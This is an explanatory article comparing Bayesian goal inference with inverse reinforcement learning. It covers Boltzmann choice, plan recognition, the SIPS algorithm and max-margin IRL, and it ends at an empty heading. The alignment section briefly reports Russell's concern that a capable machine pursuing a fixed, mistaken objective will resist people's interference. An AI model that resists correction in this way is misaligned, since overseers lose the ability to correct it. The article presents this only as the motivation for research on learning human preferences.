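# Bayesian goal inference and inverse reinforcement learning compared

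## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Goal inference is the task of working out what an agent is trying to bring about from a record of what it does. For example, someone might leave an office and turn left down a corridor. The kitchen is to the left, with a meeting room further along, and the exit is to the right. After a step or two, an observer will probably discount the exit, since a person going home would be unlikely to walk away from it. The observer can't yet tell whether the person is going to the kitchen or the meeting room, because both are in the same direction, and has to rely on prior knowledge, such as the time of day. If the person passes the kitchen without going in, the meeting room becomes the better guess.

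Two families of computational methods infer goals from behaviour. Bayesian goal inference, also called inverse planning, weighs a set of candidate goals by how well each explains the actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fits a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, under which the behaviour makes sense. Both assume that people choose actions that serve their goals, at least roughly, and use that assumption to work back from actions to goals.

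Several explanations often fit the same behaviour. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic path to the same destination as before, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand the observer didn't know about, such as posting a letter. Her movements alone don't show which explanation is right, so an observer needs prior knowledge of what people tend to want.

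### The model of choice

Both families usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward k steps from now counts γ^k times as much as the same reward now. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with golf. The state includes the current hole, score, stroke number and ball position. An action is a choice of club and shot, the transition probabilities reflect how uncertain a difficult shot is, and each shot has a reward of −1.

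A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking it now and acting well afterwards, so Q-values let us compare actions by their long-run worth.

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best Q-value available in the next state)

Planning and reinforcement learning go from a reward function to a policy. Goal inference goes the other way, and for that it needs a statement of how Q-values turn into actions. Perfect rationality is a poor choice. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a single misstep by a real person would give their true goal a probability of zero. The usual remedy is Boltzmann-rational choice, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

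P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over every available action b

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. Suppose each step in the corridor has a reward of −1 until the walker arrives, γ is 1, and the only choices are left and right. For someone who wants the kitchen, five steps to the left, going left has a Q-value of −5. Going right has a Q-value of −7, since it leaves six more steps to walk. With β = 1, the formula gives going left a probability of 0.88. With β = 0.1, the probability is 0.55, close to chance.

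The randomness can be interpreted in different ways. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists reach the same formula from a different starting point. Economists assume that people always choose the option that is best for them, but that the observer can't see some of their reasons, so their choices look random. Much of the IRL literature instead builds the randomness into the policy by adding a bonus for unpredictability to the reward. Both approaches give the same choice probabilities, but they differ on whether a detour is noise or a sign of a reason that the model has left out.

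Bayes' rule then turns the model of choice into a method of inference. For a goal g and a demonstration D, meaning a recorded sequence of states and actions,

P(g | D) = P(D | g) × P(g) / P(D)

The prior P(g) is the observer's belief about the goal before seeing any actions. The likelihood P(D | g) is the probability of the recorded actions if g were the goal, calculated by multiplying the Boltzmann probabilities of the individual steps. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, P(g | D). The transition probabilities cancel, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because the same factors appear in the numerator and the denominator.

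If the kitchen and the exit are the only candidates, with equal priors and β = 1, one step to the left raises the probability of the kitchen to 0.88 and a second raises it to 0.98. At half past five, the observer might instead start out thinking the exit is nine times as likely as the kitchen. The same two steps then raise the kitchen's probability to 0.45 and 0.86. The calculation can only divide probability among the listed goals, which researchers call the hypothesis space, so with equal priors the kitchen still reaches 0.98 after two steps to the left even if the walker is looking for the photocopier.

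### A condition to reach, or a balance of many things

The word "goal" can mean two different things. In the corridor, the goal is a condition that is either met or not, and the walker has finished once they are in the kitchen. Stuart Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes problem-solving systems of this kind, which take a goal criterion and a cost function and look for the sequence of actions that meets the criterion at the lowest cost.

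Goals can have a lot of structure. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents a demonstrator's intent as a short computer program. One example is putting utensils upright in a pot, in order of size. This goal includes an ordering and a constraint as well as an end state, and the same program still applies when the kitchen has different utensils.

Driving is different because people want safety, speed and comfort together, in some proportion that they would struggle to state. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine (*Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020) that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will answer "collision avoidance". A car that pursues only that goal drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often sat behind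 a self-driving car that had stopped in a San Francisco street for something like a plastic bag. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, gives driving as a task whose trade-offs may be hard to write down. Its method treats the driver's reward as a weighted sum of known features, whose weights represent the trade-offs.

A goal stated as a condition is easy to convert into a reward function. *Subjective functions* (2025) does this in the standard way, with a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. Converting a reward function into a condition generally loses something, because a set of weights on speed and comfort, for example, doesn't specify a state in which the task is complete.

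The loss can matter even when the observer only wants to know a person's destination. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the grocery take the same time, and the person consistently prefers the one that goes north through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer who models only destinations and distances will rate the grocery and the workplace as equally likely, while one who also knows about the preference for the park will correctly judge the workplace more likely.

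Can a reward function express every goal? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answered by working out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for it to do so. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice:

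- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences do not run in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into two gambles does not reverse the preference between them.
- **Continuity:** for any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

These four conditions are enough for a reward function, but its value may depend on everything that has happened so far. An ordinary MDP uses a reward that depends only on the latest step, and to get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Roughly, adding the same experience to the start of two histories may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, but may not change it in any other way. They proved that preferences fit such a reward, with a discount factor that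 can vary from step to step, if and only if all five conditions hold.

Real people may well violate some of these axioms. Completeness looks the most doubtful, since a person may have no view on how to rank justice against mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them. Fitting a reward function to a person's behaviour therefore assumes something about the structure of that person's preferences.

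### How the two families overlap

Bayesian methods and IRL can be combined, because "Bayesian" refers to a way of handling uncertainty and IRL is a problem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) states that problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and Bayesian IRL tackles it with Bayes' rule. Baker and colleagues, whose work is a standard example of Bayesian goal inference, say that one can describe understanding an action as either "inverse planning" or "inverse reinforcement learning".

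In practice, the two families differ in the candidates they consider and the result they return. Bayesian goal inference usually returns a posterior over structured goals, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually returns a single fitted reward function, or point estimate. Bayesian IRL lies between them, returning a posterior over reward functions.

| | Bayesian goal inference | Bayesian IRL | IRL with a point estimate |
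|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Conditions, sentences or programs | Reward functions | Reward functions |
| Result | A probability for each goal | A posterior over reward functions | One reward function, often with a policy |
| In the corridor | Kitchen 0.98, exit 0.02 | A range of plausible weights on distance, quiet and company | One set of weights |

IRL and goal recognition are not sharply separated. Elhadad and colleagues call IRL a learning paradigm and reserve the word "problem" for goal recognition, in which an observer sees part of a trajectory and must pick the goal from a finite list.

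Imitation learning is closely related to both families, but it copies a person's policy without inferring the goal behind it. A system trained this way on the corridor would learn to turn left outside the office, and it would keep turning left after the kitchen had moved. Rawat and Rust describe the same distinction in economics, using Danish car taxes as their example. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past behaviour alone could hardly show what a lower rate would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how the market would respond to tax rates the country had never tried. An inferred goal is useful in the same way, since it can apply to situations in which nobody has watched the person act.

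The problem is older than the name of either family of methods. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked which measures of performance would make a fixed rule for controlling a machine the best one, a question that engineers call inverse optimal control. In artificial intelligence, Kautz and Allen (1986) worked on plan recognition, using logic to find the plans that could explain a set of observed actions, and Charniak and Goldman had a probabilistic version by 1991. Economists studied the problem separately, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. In a key paper, Rust (1987) extended McFadden's statistical model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. Russell (1998) introduced IRL in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, Ng and Russell provided algorithms for it and found that a large set of reward functions can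 make the same behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) developed the first Bayesian version of IRL. In cognitive science, Baker and colleagues combined Bayes' rule with planning in MDPs and compared the results with the judgements of people who watched animated figures move through mazes.

### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Russell's essay describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. His complaint is that people can seldom write their objectives down completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed, mistaken objective will resist interference. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles instead:

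1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as it can.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The third principle makes goal inference central to the design. "Behaviour" is meant broadly here, so deliberately teaching a machine also counts as evidence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds on the principles to formalise alignment as a game between a person who knows the objective and a robot that has to learn it.

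The second principle matters for the choice between a posterior and a point estimate. Uncertainty about the objective is useful when more evidence may arrive, because the machine can do better by watching for longer, or by asking, before it commits itself. Averaging over the possible objectives discards the information about which questions are worth asking. Russell accepts that if nothing will ever resolve the uncertainty, the machine loses nothing by optimising the average. Bajgar and colleagues present Bayesian IRL as a way to put the three principles into practice, with the prior as the initial uncertainty and the demonstrations as the behaviour. They also observe that real-world IRL systems in robotics, navigation and driving have generally learned only a point estimate.

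Russell himself is cautious about the third principle. He told Quanta Magazine that human behaviour is so far from rational that it could be very hard to reconstruct the preferences behind it, and that those preferences also change.

For a designer choosing a method, the main measures for comparing them are data, interpretability, scale and robustness. Data is the amount of behaviour the method needs to infer a goal well. Interpretability is whether a person can read the inferred goal and notice a mistake in it. Scale is the size of the problem, in both the number of states and the number of goals considered. Robustness is how accurate the inferred goal remains when people do not act as the choice model assumes, like the walker who goes round by the park.

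## How does Bayesian goal inference work?

The calculation for the kitchen and the exit is an example of a general procedure with six steps:

1. List the candidate goals.
2. Give each goal a prior probability.
3. Plan for each goal, by computing the Q-value of every action in the states the person passes through.
4. Turn the Q-values into action probabilities with the Boltzmann formula.
5. For each goal, multiply together the probabilities of the actions the person took, then multiply the result by the goal's prior.
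6. Normalise, by dividing each goal's product by the sum of all the products.

For example, suppose someone stands in a corridor with a café three steps to the right and a library three steps to the left. Each step has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, β is 1 and the prior is even. If the walker wants the café, the Q-values are −3 for stepping right and −5 for stepping left. The gap is 2, as it was for the kitchen, so the probabilities are again 0.88 and 0.12. If the walker wants the library, the probabilities swap.

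The walker steps right. Multiplying each goal's prior probability by the likelihood of that step gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the café and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for the library. Dividing 0.44 by the sum of the two products gives the café a probability of 0.88. A second step to the right raises that probability to 0.98.

Suppose the walker takes one step right and then one left. Each goal makes one of those steps likely and the other unlikely, so the two products are equal and the probability of the café returns to 0.50. Each step to the right multiplies the odds on the café by e², or about 7.4, and each step to the left divides them by the same amount. The posterior therefore depends only on where the walker is standing, so it is the same for someone who has gone right, right, left and left as for someone who hasn't moved.

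Most people would learn something from watching a person set off towards the café, stop and turn round. The walker may have changed their mind, which makes the library the better guess, or may have left a wallet on a desk and still want the café. A model with one fixed goal and Boltzmann choice cannot represent either explanation. It can only treat one of the two steps as a random error, and it cannot determine which one.

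### Testing the method against human judgement

Baker and colleagues (2009) tested which explanations people use. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a small circle move around a grid of 17 by 9 squares. The instructions described the circle as a member of an intelligent alien species. The grid had three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. In each of 99 clips, the animation stopped partway along the path, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

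The researchers compared the average ratings with four models. All four used Boltzmann choice, but they differed in what a goal could be:

- **Fixed goal:** the agent heads for one place until it gets there, so any detour is noise.
- **Changing goal:** the agent may switch to another goal after any step.
- **Subgoal:** the agent has one final goal but may want to pass through another place first.
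- **Last move only:** the agent's goal may change freely at every step, so only the latest move counts as evidence.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the agent had been pursuing at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four complete journeys by the same agent and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's answers.

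| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model gave the 0.50 in the corridor example. If the walker instead has a one-in-four chance of choosing a goal again after each step, a step right followed by a step left gives the library a probability of 0.67. An observer who looks only at the last step gives it 0.88.

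The last-move model did almost as well as the changing-goal model in the first experiment, so the 0.97 is not strong evidence by itself that people reason about plans. All four models made similar predictions on most clips. They differed on clips where the latest moves fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path did not. For example, when an agent went round the wall instead of through the gap, viewers thought B was less likely, since the gap was the shortest way to B. They were using a route the agent hadn't taken as evidence, which requires working out the agent's options. If the agent then turned towards B, viewers quickly switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still rated A more likely.

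The third experiment shows how an observer can tell a subgoal from a random detour. Enough subgoals will explain any path perfectly, so a good fit is not enough to infer one. A Bayesian observer therefore gives more complicated goals a lower prior. A single small detour on the way home from work is probably chance, but if a person makes the same detour from several starting places, a stop at the shops becomes the better explanation. The changing-goal model did badly here because it treated each detour as a change of mind and so predicted more changes later.

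The kinds of goals an observer considers also affect how irrational the agent appears. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted the ratings best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β at 2. The lower β implies a noisier agent, because the fixed-goal model had to treat purposeful turns as noise.

### Likelihoods from the cost of plans

Planning for each goal is usually the expensive step. The method of Baker and colleagues needs a Q-value for every action in every state under every goal, which is feasible in a small maze but not in a large problem. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to avoid most of that work. A classical planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and finds a cheap sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Their method runs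 such a planner twice for each candidate goal G:

1. Find the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions O in the right order. Call its cost c(G, O).
2. Find the cheapest plan for G that doesn't include them. Call its cost c(G, not O).

The difference between the costs gives the likelihood:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)]))

If the observed actions would take someone with goal G far out of their way, the difference is large and the likelihood is close to 0. If avoiding those actions would require a much worse plan, the likelihood is close to 1. The planner needs no changes. Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the problem description that becomes true once the observed actions have all happened in order. They then ask the planner for one plan that ends with the marker true and another that ends with it false. The method also works when the observer misses some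 actions, because the first plan only has to contain the ones the observer saw.

In the corridor, every route to the café includes the first step to the right, so that step's likelihood under the café is 1. A trip to the library takes 5 steps with that first step and 3 without it, so the step's likelihood under the library is 0.12. The café's posterior is 0.89, close to the earlier 0.88. If the walker then steps back, a trip to either destination takes 5 steps with the detour and 3 without it, and the posterior returns to 0.50. This faster calculation therefore has the same problem with backtracking.

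Bayesian goal inference copes well with inefficient paths. Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent that crosses an 11 by 11 grid with six possible goals and ends up at goal E, but doesn't take a shortest route to any of them. Their earlier method accepted a goal only if some optimal plan matched the observations, so it would have ruled out all six. The new method ranks the goals by probability instead. After six moves, the observed path makes the trip to goal A about 3.2 units longer than the best alternative, and the trip to goal C only 0.8 units longer, so C is more probable than A. By the eleventh move, E is clearly the most probable.

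The formula is an approximation because it considers only the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Suppose a goal has four plans of equal cost, and only one includes the observed actions. Counting all four plans would make the observations a third as likely as their absence, but the formula makes the two equally likely. The method also assumes that each action has a predictable effect and that both the agent and the observer know the starting situation.

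In tests on six kinds of problem, accuracy depended on the quality of the planner. One task was to infer which of 20 words someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks. Given half of the actions, inference with an optimal planner always ranked the right word first or tied for first, but it took about 24 minutes per problem. A planner that returned the best plans it could find in four minutes did equally well. A planner that accepted the first plan it found took less than a minute but succeeded only 54% of the time.

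### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Comparing plan costs fails when a person has made a mistake they can't undo. For example, suppose a person in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. They use their only key on the first door without collecting the other keys, and get stuck in front of the second. A human observer can easily see that they wanted the blue gem. But no plan that includes those actions reaches it, so the plan-cost formula gives the blue gem a likelihood of zero.

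*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by changing the model of the person. In the Boltzmann model, people know the value of every action but sometimes pick a worse one. In the paper's model, people instead carry out their plans faithfully, but the plans may be poor because people don't think far enough ahead.

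The model uses a standard planning method called A* search, which explores possible situations in order of lowest estimated total cost. This estimate is the cost so far plus a rough guess at the cost still to come. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues changed the search so that it picks the next situation at random, favouring promising ones, and stops after a limited number of situations. This limit also varies at random and averages 38 in their main experiments. When the search reaches the limit, the simulated person follows the partial plan to the last situation explored, then searches again from there. They also search again if something unexpected happens. In the maze, the rough guess is a distance that ignores locked doors, so the simulated people often walk straight up to a door without the key they need.

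Backtracking now counts as evidence about the goal. Someone who turns back on the way to the café to fetch a wallet is acting as a short-sighted planner who wants coffee would. The same trip makes little sense for someone who wants to read in the library, where they don't need a wallet. How far the person went before turning back also matters. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares a person who goes back for their keys after one step out of the house, which looks like a slip, with one who gets all the way to the bus stop first, which looks like a failure to plan.

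An exact posterior under this model would require adding up every plan the person might have made, which is impossible in practice. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the algorithm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed, approximates it with a set of guesses called particles. Each particle contains a possible goal and a possible plan, along with a weight that reflects how well it has matched the observations. SIPS works as follows:

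1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior. Start each one with an empty plan and a weight of 1.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether a few particles hold most of the weight. If so, resample: copy particles in proportion to their weights, so that poor guesses tend to disappear.
3. Optionally, after resampling, propose changes to the particles. One kind of change swaps in a goal that is close to the person's current position, which can bring back a goal that the algorithm dropped too early. Another makes a new plan from around the point where the old one stopped matching the person's behaviour. A standard acceptance rule (Metropolis–Hastings) decides whether to keep each change.
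4. Move each particle forward by one step. If its plan already covers the new situation, keep the plan. If not, draw a new search budget and extend the plan.
5. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation, given the situation that the particle predicted.
6. Repeat from step 2 for each new observation. At any point, a goal's posterior probability is its share of the total weight.

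Most particles already have a plan for the next step, so SIPS does little new planning at any one time. It also never has to work out a complete policy for each goal in advance.

### What the 2020 experiments compared

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four settings. In Taxi, the observer had to work out where a taxi was taking its passenger. Doors, Keys & Gems was the maze with locked doors, and Block Words was a version of the lettered-block task. Intrusion Detection involved a hacker attacking a set of servers. The number of possible states ranged from 125 in Taxi to about 10³⁰ in Intrusion Detection.

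They compared SIPS with a baseline they called "Bayesian IRL". For each goal on the list, the baseline set a reward of 1 for reaching it and computed a Boltzmann policy in advance. It then used those policies and a uniform prior to calculate an exact posterior over the list. This is the same procedure as in the corridor, and it is Bayesian goal inference over a finite set of goals. The experiment therefore compared two models of how people plan, and it doesn't show whether Bayesian goal inference is better than IRL.

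The baseline computed its policies with value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state until the estimates settle. A second version had an unfair advantage because it was given the states that the test trajectories would visit and could concentrate on those. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the trajectory, and its average computing time per step.

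| Setting | Goals | SIPS | Baseline | Baseline with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 (2.55 s) | 0.92 (0.16 s) | 0.86 (0.12 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.74 (0.86 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7.01 s) |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 (4.15 s) | 0.56 (63.6 s) | 0.96 (2.12 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 (28.0 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6.00 s) |

SIPS beat the ordinary baseline easily in the three larger settings. In two of them, the baseline did no better than guessing, because value iteration couldn't cover enough states to produce useful policies. In Taxi, where value iteration had only 125 states to cover, the baseline was more accurate late in the trajectory and about 16 times faster. SIPS was more accurate early on, ranking the true goal first 53% of the time after a quarter of the trajectory, compared with 33% for the baseline.

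The last column suggests that the baseline's main weakness was the amount of computation its policies required. With that limitation removed, Boltzmann choice picked the true goal slightly more often than SIPS in all four settings at this late stage. The test data also favoured SIPS to some extent, because the researchers generated the non-optimal trajectories with the same planning model and settings that SIPS assumes. The times are only a rough guide, since the two methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages.

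The supplement to the paper includes a third method, adapted from Ramírez and Geffner. It compares the optimal plan that begins with the actions seen so far with the optimal plan overall. After three-quarters of the trajectory, this method was at least as accurate as SIPS in every setting, but took up to 30 times as long per step. Most of these settings don't allow irreversible mistakes, so the averages hardly test the situation SIPS was designed for.

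A separate comparison with human judgement did include such mistakes. Eight people (five, according to the supplement) watched ten trajectories in the gem maze, six of which involved backtracking or failure. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the baseline with advance knowledge. In one trajectory, the agent set off towards the yellow gem, then went back for a second key that it needed for the blue one. People and SIPS both switched to blue, but the baseline kept favouring yellow, because under Boltzmann choice an agent can easily undo its steps by accident. The pilot study was small, but its result fits the corridor example.

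Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on behaviour that didn't match its assumptions. When the settings matched, it ranked the true goal first 73% of the time in the gem maze and 87% of the time in Block Words, again after three-quarters of the trajectory. The results for other agents were:

| Source of the behaviour | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with matching settings | 0.73 | 0.87 |
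| Planner that gives up its search much sooner | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimal agent | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

SIPS worked fairly well on real people, but the test was limited to five volunteers solving puzzles. Accuracy fell most when the agent's behaviour was close to random. One Block Words agent used a very crude estimate of how far it was from its goal, and SIPS identified that goal only 43% of the time. Giving SIPS the same estimate didn't help, so the agent's behaviour probably contained too little information about its goal.

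In a larger follow-up study of human observers, Alanqary and colleagues analysed answers from 18 people in the gem maze and 27 in Block Words. They extended the model to include two more kinds of mistake. A person may temporarily have the wrong goal in mind, such as a misspelling of the intended word, or may slip while carrying out a sound plan. In the gem maze, the model that allowed for both planning mistakes and slips had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements.

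The models differed most clearly when an agent used up a key and could no longer reach the red gem. People recognised red as the goal as soon as the first door opened, and the extended model also inferred red. The Boltzmann model assigned more probability to yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach. When the agent had only taken a few false steps, however, models with only random action errors fitted people's judgements slightly better. People seem to allow for several kinds of mistake and choose between them according to the situation.

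### Inferring beliefs along with goals

So far, the person has known where everything is. But people also turn back when they find out they were wrong. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spaces. The student can see the Korean truck in the nearer space. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the other space, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people infer that he wanted food from the Mexican truck, which isn't in the scene, and had hoped to find it behind the building.

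To reach that conclusion, an observer has to infer the student's beliefs and desires together. The researchers replaced the MDP with a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the situation and acts on its beliefs about the rest. For a single action a, Bayes' rule becomes

P(b₀, b₁, d, v, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | v, b₀) × P(v | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

Here s is the real situation, v is what the person sees, b₀ and b₁ are the person's beliefs before and after seeing it, and d is what the person wants. From right to left, the formula combines the observer's prior, the probability of seeing v in that situation, the change in the person's beliefs, and the probability of the action given those beliefs and desires. The action probability again follows Boltzmann choice, except that the person plans using their own beliefs about the world, which may be wrong.

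In the corridor example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a person who wants the library wrongly believes it is three steps to the right. After two steps to the right, the probability that the walker wants the café is 0.90, compared with 0.98 when the observer assumed that the walker knew the way. Most of the remainder is a 0.09 probability that the walker wants the library but is mistaken about where it is. More steps to the right can't separate these two explanations, because the walker would move the same way in either case. The observer has to wait and see what the walker does on reaching the café.

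Baker and colleagues (2017) tested their model on 73 versions of the food-truck story with 16 people. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements of what the student wanted and 0.78 with their judgements of what he had believed. When the model assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. So even an observer who cares only about what someone wants will do better by considering what they believe. A simpler model, based only on the direction of movement, matched people's judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model, at 0.77, but did worse on desires, at 0.62.

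In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out where three hidden food carts were from the agent's path alone. The full model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91, and the movement-based model's at 0.61. An observer can therefore use someone's behaviour to learn about the world as well as about the person.

Baker and colleagues (2017) caution that although their experiments show that people interpret others as roughly rational planners, people may not really plan that way. People may well be good at walking to get food, which is a simple and very old kind of problem, but in other areas of life observers might overestimate how rational people are. A model can therefore agree closely with human observers and still be wrong about the person they are watching.

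Later work has kept the same basic structure. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers goals and beliefs together, using Boltzmann choice with estimated plan costs, so it doesn't need exact Q-values. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) extends SIPS to infer preferences and other mental states as well as goals. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of which mental states to include in the model, which researchers used to make by hand.

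Most of these methods are limited to a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones, as Zandonati and colleagues point out. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses this by generating possible goals from what the observer sees and then filtering them with Bayes' rule. Some newer systems use language models to suggest possible goals.

Researchers can also choose the setting in which they watch someone. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats this choice as an experimental design problem, where the aim is to find environments in which a person's actions will reveal the most. If the café and the library are at opposite ends of the corridor, an observer can learn a lot about which one the walker wants from a single step, but if both are at the same end, the observer learns nothing about this from the first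 few steps.

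## How does inverse reinforcement learning work?

Bayesian goal inference starts from a list of candidate goals, whereas IRL usually has to search the whole range of possible reward functions for one that accounts for the demonstrations. It usually has no list to start from because there are infinitely many ways to weigh, for example, speed against comfort.

Ng and Russell found that a great many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. If every state has a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good, so that reward function fits anything a person does. Someone who always turns left towards the kitchen may be pursuing a reward of 1 in the kitchen, a reward of 100 there, or a small reward for every step to the left. Rawat and Rust describe IRL algorithms as different principles for choosing one reward function from the many that fit.

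### Choosing the reward with the largest margin

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the simplest case, where the observer knows the person's entire policy and the policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field, sets out their main result. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

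Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π gives the transition probabilities under the person's own action, P_a gives them under the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore means that the person's own action leads, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one the alternative leads to.

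This condition is linear in the rewards, so linear programming, a standard and efficient optimisation method, can find rewards that satisfy it. Among these, Ng and Russell chose the reward function that makes the person's action better than the next best one by the largest margin, with the size of the rewards capped. They also penalised the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger penalty gives a simpler reward function.

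An observer seldom knows someone's whole policy. To infer rewards when only some trajectories are available, Ng and Russell described each state by a few features, such as a car's speed, and made the reward a weighted sum of them. Their algorithm finds weights under which the person does better than a set of computer-generated policies, adds the best policy for those weights to the set, and repeats.

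### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004) developed this loop to find a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's reward is. They no longer tried to find the true reward.

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's expected discounted reward is w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected reward under every possible w, including the unknown true one. If the two sets of feature expectations are only within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε.

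The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a limit on their overall size, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is very small, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations and go back to step 2.

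Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always stops after a limited number of rounds. It produces a set of policies, which a designer can inspect to pick one. Alternatively, the system can choose a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities set so that its average behavior matches the demonstrator's.

Abbeel and Ng tested this method in a driving simulator with 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The learned policies reproduced all five styles recognisably. The learned reward weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the style of hitting as many cars as possible. Some of the matches were loose. In the car-hitting style, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% under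 the learned policy.

These weights look sensible, but Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The theory guarantees performance, which is much more useful for building a car that drives as well as the demonstrator than for learning what the demonstrator cares about.

### Why imperfect behaviour breaks the margin

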